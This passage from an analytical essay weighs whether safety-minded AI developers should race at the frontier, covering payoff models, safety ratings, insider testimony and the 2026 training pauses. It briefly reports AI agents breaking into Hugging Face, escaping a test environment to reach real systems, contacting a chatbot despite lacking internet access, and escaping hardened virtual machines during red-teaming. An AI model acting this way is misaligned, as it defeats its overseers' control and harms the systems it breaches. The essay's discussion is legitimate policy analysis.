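| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because A never does worse by racing and does better if B races. So their case relies heavily on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If B is certain to race when A races, A does better by holding back if this brings B's chance of racing below two-thirds. The exact figure means little, because the payoffs only rank the outcomes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows that a high enough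 risk of doom would change that ranking, so that neither side would gain by breaking a pause the other kept.

They don't say whether a country should race if its opponent is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic. In 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier AI, and talented people were still moving between countries. Their argument is stronger for governments than for companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are already releasing models within weeks of each other, and neither could expect to stop the other just by holding back.

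### The best case for joining

A careful developer has a strong case for entering if a rival is already close to building AI, is much less careful, and wouldn't go much faster because of one more competitor. Suppose c is 0.80, r is 0.40 and d is 0.01. If the developer has an even chance of leading, entering raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 59%. It should enter even if its chance of leading is only 3%. Anyone who thinks careful developers should never join a race would have to explain why joining this one is wrong.

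These conditions are hard to meet together. A newcomer probably can't catch a rival that has nearly finished, and a newcomer strong enough to catch up gives the rival a reason to hurry or skip some tests. A rival already going as fast as it can might not speed up, but it can still become less careful.

A large advantage makes it easier to race safely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a big enough subsidy to one developer can produce any desired level of safety, because that developer can be careful and still win. A leader may also have less to fear from a distant rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a state that is behind and not very capable, and finds that it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. So a careful developer with a long lead has a good reason to keep it, provided it uses some of that time to improve safety, though a one-month lead leaves little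 time for this.

A cautious newcomer might make the others slow down, in which case d would be negative. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can do this in some conditions, and that a private firm can too if it convincingly commits to moving slowly. But this supports joining without racing. The others slow down because they believe the newcomer won't try to beat them, and a company that promises to stay at the front is telling them that it will.

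The calculation also changes once a developer has joined. If it left, its researchers and chips might go to its rivals, who would also keep what they had learned from it. Suppose joining made everyone less safe by five points, but leaving would recover only two of them. The slightly more careful developer, whose extra care is worth three points, was wrong to join and would now be wrong to leave. A company in this position can truthfully say that quitting would make things worse, but that doesn't show that it should have joined or that the next company should.

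## Has having careful developers at the frontier made AI safer?

A careful developer that joins the race makes AI safer only if its extra care reduces risk by more than the hurry it causes adds. This can now be checked against more than ten years of history, because people worried about AI helped start all three of the leading American AI companies.

We can check whether rivals are less careful mostly by comparing what companies do. It is harder to check whether having a careful developer at the frontier helps, because that requires comparing the real world with one in which, for example, nobody founded Anthropic. The record shows what rivals did after a careful developer acted, but not what they would have done otherwise. The next best evidence is whether anyone else was about to do the same thing. Critics need this evidence as much as admirers do, since anyone who blames Anthropic for speeding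 up AI is also making a claim about how fast AI would have advanced without it.

### Research, safety frameworks and laws

Anthropic's oldest reason for being at the frontier is that safety research needs the strongest models. The history of one important method partly supports this. In 2017 a group that included Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, which didn't require a frontier language model. But Amodei then wanted a stronger language model to try it on, because people couldn't have a meaningful conversation about values with a weak one. The method also made language models easier to sell, so it may have sped up AI development as well as making AI safer.

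Some of Anthropic's research would probably have happened elsewhere. Chris Olah, one of its founders, was already studying the inner workings of AI models at OpenAI. Without Anthropic, he and his colleagues might have continued there or at Google DeepMind, perhaps with less money and freedom. Anthropic can take credit only for the difference it made to their work, which nobody has measured.

A better candidate is the safety framework, a policy that requires stricter precautions for more powerful models. Anthropic published the industry's first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. Amodei had hoped for this kind of "race to the top", in which a careful company sets an example that others feel they have to match. The timing is consistent with that, but the British government had asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI summit that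 autumn, so they would have had to write something anyway. Anthropic may deserve some credit for the request, though, because it had been promoting the idea to British and American officials.

Only some developers have followed the careful ones' example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine developers, finds that five American companies have published and updated fuller safety frameworks, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The French company Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index have not published a full one. Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

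Anthropic also claims to have improved the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped to pass three transparency laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. By June 2026 he thought it was time for those rules, and he now wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release.

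A frontier developer could help here. When a legislator hears that a rule would ruin the industry, they can point to a leading company that is willing to accept it, which a think tank can't offer. But Anthropic had used its influence differently in 2024, when California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047. The bill would have let the state sue developers over inadequate safety plans before anyone was harmed. Anthropic opposed this and asked for a law that would deter companies by holding them liable after a catastrophe. It gave the bill only lukewarm support after legislators amended it. The governor vetoed the bill. Without Anthropic, California might have had a stronger law sooner or no law at all, since much of the industry also opposed SB 1047.

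The pattern continued in 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. OpenAI, which also began as a careful alternative, is a worse example of how such companies influence policy. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company's influence over policy helps the public only while the company wants stronger rules than the public would otherwise get.

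### Each founder distrusted the last company

The main drawback of adding careful developers is that each is another competitor. DeepMind came first. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who worries about extinction from AI, and Google later bought it. Altman and Musk distrusted Google and DeepMind, so they started OpenAI in 2015. Amodei and his colleagues came to distrust Altman and left to start Anthropic in 2021. According to the journalist Karen Hao, several of them had taken concerns about Altman's behaviour to OpenAI's board members, and Amodei later often used the phrase "unlike Sam" in company updates.

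Musk also complained that OpenAI had become a profit-maximising company under Microsoft's control, and started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who had worried in 2017 about Musk becoming a dictator, also left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

Each founder may have been right about the previous company. That would further weaken the build-first argument, because it would mean that careful developers often don't stay careful, at least in the opinion of people who worked there. Anyone starting a new company should expect a fair chance that their own staff will one day leave and start another. Meanwhile, the older companies remain, and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic are all still racing one another.

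Newcomers have their own reasons to hurry. One of the people who left with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training frontier models would keep rising, so "we're on a clock". A group that had waited a few years to start a careful company might not have been able to afford one.

A more favourable reading of this history is that, without these companies, the frontier might now belong to developers who care much less about safety. That is a serious possibility, but it depends on whether those developers were ready to build the same thing.

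### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, a critic from the AI safety community that supported Anthropic, argues that nobody else was ready. In Ellen's view, Anthropic's leading researchers acted as "moderate accelerationists". Ellen says they worried about safety and tried to delay some releases but still sped AI up, and did most of the damage before Anthropic existed.

At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the precursors to ChatGPT. Hao, whose reporting Ellen relies on, writes that Amodei wanted to scale up the company's language model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that OpenAI would have a lead it could use to make the model safe. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. In January 2020, he and three other future founders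 of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks the paper drew competitors' attention to the idea of scaling faster.

OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 that June, which according to Ellen was not what Amodei had intended. In this small real example of Bostrom's advice to build quickly and launch slowly, the building went to plan, but the people who wanted a slow launch didn't control the release.

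Ellen's most telling evidence is that rivals were slow to follow OpenAI. Google had invented the type of model OpenAI used, and after GPT-3 came out, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model. Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them more than two years later. Hao reports that Chinese companies, too, began spending heavily only after ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If so, OpenAI's founders were wrong when they assumed that "somebody will build it soon anyway", and OpenAI itself helped to make that assumption true.

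This is real evidence, because it concerns companies that could have gone faster and didn't. But it can't show how long they would have kept holding back. Computing power was getting cheaper, and one ambitious start-up would have been enough to end their restraint.

Ellen's case is weaker for the years after 2021. Anthropic held back the first Claude, and OpenAI set off the rush with ChatGPT. Ellen points out that Anthropic later introduced models that could read much longer texts than ChatGPT could, and was the first to release an agent that operates a computer's browser, but admits that neither was a major advance. Ellen also grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but still considers it reckless. So most of the evidence counts against starting OpenAI to beat Google, although some of the people responsible went on to found Anthropic.

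Ellen openly says that the case is one-sided, and it drew several replies:

- An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 called many of the factual claims wrong and said they would have quit years ago if they agreed with Ellen. The employee relied partly on private information and gave few details, so outsiders can't check this.
- Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, replied that its founders would have had no trouble finding money elsewhere. He also conceded that it is hard to tell whether such investments do good or harm.
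- Another reader argued that if worried people refuse to build AI, the main effect is that unworried people build it, and the slowdown is much smaller.
- The same reader accepted that GPT-3 sped AI up without directly making it safer, but thought that earlier was still better. Chips keep improving, so companies that discovered large models later would have scaled them up more abruptly, with less time to study each generation.

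The argument about unworried people works well for an ordinary engineer, whose job someone else will usually take, but badly for founders who did something nobody else was doing. The reader who made the argument agreed that Anthropic's leaders had probably brought AI forward significantly. On the point about chips, Ellen replied that the boom itself drove investment in better ones. Ellen admitted not knowing how to model the overall effect, and I don't think anyone else knows either.

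### Ratings of developers' care

The Future of Life Institute published its latest ratings in July 2026. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
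|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades support the claim that some rivals are less careful. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored well above Meta, as one would expect if founders who worry about AI make their companies more careful. xAI is an exception, because it received a failing grade even though Musk has warned about AI for years.

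Anthropic's lead over the companies it is racing is much smaller. It scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI, just over a third of a letter grade. In existential safety, the area that matters most to the build-first argument, both companies have a D+. This grade covers their plans and research for controlling AI that may exceed human abilities.

The gap of nearly two letter grades between Anthropic and the Chinese developers partly reflects different habits of disclosure, since Chinese companies tend to follow government rules instead of publishing their own frameworks. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation to allow for this, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− on current harms, above Meta's D−, and both did better overall than xAI, which is also American. The evidence fits the claim that Chinese developers are less careful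 than the three American leaders, but not that they are less careful than American developers in general.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public documents and can't verify what companies tell it, so its grades partly measure openness. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, opposes racing to AGI, so a sceptic could fairly suspect its experts of grading every company too harshly, but that would affect the grades more than the ranking.

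The grades are also some evidence that companies are not in a race to the top. Of the eight companies the institute had rated the previous winter, only Meta's grade improved, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Two new indicators and a new expert on the panel may explain some of these changes.

The experts saw evidence only up to 3 June, before the summer's accidents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In another, Anthropic's models left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the companies announced these accidents about a week apart and that both paused some evaluations. So the two highest-rated developers had the same kind of failure at about the same time, and Anthropic's extra care wasn't enough to prevent it. This doesn't show that the two are equally careful,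 because a company that runs more tests and watches them more closely will find more accidents, and a developer that has reported none may not have looked for them.

### What insiders say

Some of the best evidence about how careful the developers are comes from people who have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, rather than fake.

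According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), a Chinese news report, Coxon believes that many people at OpenAI don't really understand the risk from superintelligence, while Anthropic understands it better but can't leave the race. This supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful, and it comes from someone with no wish to flatter the company. But it weakens the claim that understanding the risk leads a company to behave differently.

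His evidence is limited. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but predicted that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, which makes him more believable, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Coxon also accuses Anthropic of speeding up the race. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), another Chinese report, he says the company largely started the recent race for recursive self-improvement because it thought one was inevitable. He says OpenAI then had to drop projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. If he is right, this is an example of the harm from an extra competitor, which both companies say they fear. One former employee's account isn't enough to establish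 why OpenAI dropped Sora, which may also have been a poor business. In the same report, Amodei answers that if Anthropic goes too slowly, the technology will end up with the wrong people, which also makes disaster more likely. That argument works only if OpenAI is one of the wrong people or China is much less than seven months behind.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He said the company was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Anthropic might still find a plan, perhaps with help from its own models. But the case for building first depends on the careful developer being likely to succeed, and Hubinger, who is responsible for this work, declines to say that Anthropic is.

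Axios quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The companies' own experts seem to disagree more about whether to keep going before the problem is solved than about whether it has been solved.

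Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available developers and still not good enough. In his view, if alignment turns out to be easy, OpenAI will probably manage it too, and if it requires far more than any company is now trying, Anthropic will fail along with everyone else. Anthropic's extra care therefore decides the outcome only if the problem is too hard for OpenAI but manageable for a slightly better company.

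## What developers did when their own safety conditions became costly

A slightly more careful company makes a difference only if it acts differently from its competitors when care puts it at a disadvantage. A developer whose optimism is really conditional should sometimes find that it hasn't met the condition, and stop or delay its work. One that has never done so may have been well prepared every time, or it may never have let the condition affect its plans.

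Four questions help to separate a serious commitment from a vague one:

1. Did the developer state the trigger in advance?
2. Does the commitment apply whatever rivals do?
3. Who decides whether the developer has reached the trigger?
4. Has the developer paid a cost to keep the commitment?

A developer that doesn't name what would trigger its commitment can decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable, and one that judges its own case has a reason to be lenient. The question about rivals matters because many promises apply only if competitors are behind or equally cautious, so they can lapse in the middle of a close race, when people most need them. Better drafting can address every question except the one about cost.

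### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company restated its central promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It defined groups of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and said which capabilities would require each one. GovAI, which studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy committed Anthropic to pausing both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI also says that frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

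Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then publicly acknowledge how risky AI had become and press the US government to act.

Anthropic did accept some expense to keep its promise. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, which include costly filters against help with biological weapons. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing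 an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards than to steal one. This argument is reasonable, but a company might also make such a change because it couldn't meet the standard in time, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the promise was closer to constraining it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised one when it launched the previous model.

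### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The company has revised it several times since, and explains the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

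This is the build-first argument again, used against pausing. But Anthropic also says the situation "has not yet arisen" and only looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up its promise because of a problem it expected, before the promise had forced it to stop anything.

A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise first. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also defends Anthropic with a hypothetical. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

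That is true of stopping for good, but much less clear for a short pause. Take the reader's figures and give Anthropic an even chance of leading, so that the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a pause cut its chance of leading to 40%, the pause would still break even if it raised Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to 85%, because

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.70.

It is unclear whether a few months of work on safeguards would achieve that, but a company has to answer that question before it rules out waiting. Anthropic's worry is most convincing for a long pause, which its old promise could have required if adequate safeguards had taken years to develop.

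Anthropic could also have kept the promise and relied on its exception for reckless rivals. Until February, its default was to wait until its safeguards were adequate, and it had to point to a rival's behaviour to justify doing less. Now it promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models and safeguards, and when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic can now continue where the old policy required it to wait.

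### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios:

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
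| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs |
| General upleveling | A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

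None of the scenarios commits Anthropic to waiting in the case the build-first argument describes, where a careless rival is close behind. If the rival is about a month behind, Anthropic's lead is too small to trigger its promise to delay as the leader. Its promise to wait until it matches its competitors' safety doesn't apply either, because that promise requires all the close competitors to be careful. Anthropic might still copy a good safeguard from someone else, but it doesn't promise to delay while it does so.

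So if the argument's premises about rivals are true, Anthropic is not bound by its promise to delay. If its close rivals are all careful, the promise applies, but Anthropic has much less reason to race them. The argument and the promise both apply only when Anthropic has a long lead over careless rivals, and the promise then ends once that lead is no longer significant.

The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not count merely because progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. If other things slowed research enough to keep the overall pace the same, Anthropic would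 expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. This may be a sensible way to detect runaway recursive self-improvement, but AI could be doing much of Anthropic's research before either promise applied.

Anthropic hasn't lowered its opinion of what safety requires. In the same policy, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate AI research should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, and logging and analysing all its critical development work. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't guarantee safety on its own. The gap between its recommendations for all developers and its own commitments is a fair measure of how much safety it thinks it may have to give up to keep racing.

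### What Anthropic offers instead

Anthropic has a partial answer in its policy, where it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It made this explicit in April, after readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer language. Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop".

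Every company is free to pause, so reserving the right to pause isn't a commitment. Amodei's sentence is stronger because it doesn't depend on rivals. But it is about whether anyone can build AI safely at all, and a developer could believe for years that this is possible while its current safeguards were inadequate. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

Anthropic's new disclosure requirements are more substantial. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and it justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers, it must also explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how that comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. This could improve on the 2023 policy by letting critics check the claim that rivals are less careful.

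Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. When comparisons with rivals play a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they can't stop a training run, and Anthropic may get their comments after it has decided to go ahead.

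In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz gives a mixed verdict on Anthropic's conduct. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz says that it sometimes does the right thing at its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. He also doubts the value of its "Race to the Top". Amodei admits that a company sets a more effective example when it leads, but that its leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current standards are far too low, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the extra speed.

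### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stages of building AGI could become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

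This promise fits the build-first argument better than anything in Anthropic's policy. Someone who wants a careful developer to build first shouldn't mind which careful developer it is. Two careful companies racing each other add danger without adding much care, and the promise would turn them into one project.

OpenAI hasn't stopped competing with anyone under this clause. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since the Future of Life Institute's experts rate it a little above OpenAI for safety. OpenAI can reply that the two companies are roughly level, so Anthropic isn't about to reach AGI *before* it does. That is a fair reading, but it would let two companies that stay level race all the way to AGI without either having to help the other. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, how close the rival is, and what counts as AGI. Unless someone else judges at least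 one of those things, a company that has promised to give up the race will probably never decide that the time has come.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mention rivals in their safety frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that some of its measures would do much less good if only one company used them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

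OpenAI's version is stricter because the company must explain itself publicly before relaxing its safety conditions. But all three leading American developers have now written that a careless competitor could change how careful they are. Whether such promises can still support an industry-wide slowdown depends on how companies would check on each other.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

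Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise that it never published. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argues that the company's leaders gave early supporters the impression that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. One of those supporters, the investor Dustin Moskovitz, reportedly understood from Amodei that Anthropic wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Anthropic is now one of the two leading developers.

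In 2023, Anthropic said publicly that it generally withheld its capabilities research and had delayed releasing the first Claude. These statements were weaker than a promise not to release the best model, but a sympathetic listener could easily have heard that promise in "we don't want to speed up the field". Both sides may be describing the same conversations honestly.

If Samin is right, Anthropic got money, staff and goodwill for a restraint it later abandoned. Even if he is wrong, some of its supporters backed a company they would have judged differently had they known its plans. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without a record of what Anthropic's leaders said in private, so the dispute is better evidence about informal assurances than about Anthropic. A company gives up almost nothing by offering an assurance without writing down what would trigger it, and its supporters can't show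 later that the company has broken it.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence about cost comes from the second half of 2026, when both companies delayed work on their most advanced models.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and paused some training for two weeks from late July. On 7 August it said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would pause any work on Astra that didn't meet stronger security standards.

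So OpenAI acted partly on a threshold it had published beforehand and partly because an accident had caught it unprepared. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in mid-August, while smaller runs continued.

The safety measures seem to have been a real burden on OpenAI, though one that is hard to measure. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), 刘 reports that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitored. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later ones. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. This made it a bad time to slow down,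 but also gave OpenAI a reason to look for a respectable excuse. Some commenters wondered whether companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. They had no evidence that OpenAI was doing this, but nobody outside the company could rule it out.

OpenAI's first pause wasn't long enough. On 20 September, a month after the company announced its improvements, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that the incident "exposed a gap" in its controls. The company stopped running its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further.

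On 23 October, four weeks after disclosing the second pause, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had tightened security and cut off internet access, and also disclosed a flaw in widely used software. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack its defences. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain a program. The delay was therefore worthwhile because OpenAI used at least some of it to find dangers it hadn't known about.

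These pauses also test Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. OpenAI slowed down for about six weeks in total without any agreement from its rivals. By November its latest model was still one of the top two on Epoch AI's index, so it hadn't lost its place at the frontier or its ability to study frontier models. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI stopped only part of its work and the models it held back may not have been due for release until later, but it suggests that a careful developer can pause for several weeks without losing its place at the frontier.

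### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

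Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to what a conditional optimist should want than OpenAI's pauses were, because Anthropic found its own safeguards inadequate and waited before anything went wrong. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was longer than the one-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenAI could have overtaken Anthropic if it had been working at full speed.

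However, one reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time that autumn because of its own safety problems. Anthropic may therefore have lost little ground to its closest rival by delaying. The delay was still just as useful, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would wait while OpenAI pulled ahead.

Another reader asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would then spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replies that the company has made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. That offers some protection against a lie, but less against a flattering description of the delay, because Anthropic didn't publish the standard it was waiting to meet and announced the delay only after it had begun.

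Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. On that view, six weeks is a good sign about Anthropic's intentions but does very little to reduce the danger.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, its researchers would go without the newest one about 15% of the time. They could keep using the previous model, so the wait would slow them by much less than 15%. But the rule has a trigger and a fixed length, and Anthropic announced it in advance and did not make it conditional on what rivals do. Amodei says he hopes to formalise steps like these over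 time.

### Scoring the commitments

| Commitment or delay | Trigger stated in advance? | Applies whatever rivals do? | Who decides? | Cost paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | Yes, though it revised the details | Mostly | Anthropic | Safeguards, but no announced pause |
| Anthropic's three scenarios, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | No | Anthropic, with some outside review | No announced delay |
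| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Roughly | No, it needs a careful rival close to success | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Not necessarily | OpenAI | Paused some work on Astra |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | Not necessarily | Google DeepMind | No announced pause |
| Anthropic's alleged promise not to push the frontier | No | Unclear | Anthropic | Held back the first Claude |
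| OpenAI's second pause, 2026 | No, it followed an escape | Yes | OpenAI | About four weeks |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026 | No | Yes, so far | Anthropic | At least six weeks, if the delay is real |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Yes, so far | Anthropic | Too early to tell |

Developers hadn't promised the longest delays in this table beforehand. Apart from OpenAI's work on Astra, the most detailed promises haven't led to an announced delay in training. Developers have been willing to stop for a few weeks even when their written policies didn't require it. That is encouraging about the people now in charge, but a company can decide against a voluntary pause, and that choice will be harder when the delay is longer or a rival is about to overtake it.

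## How to judge a promise to slow down if rivals do

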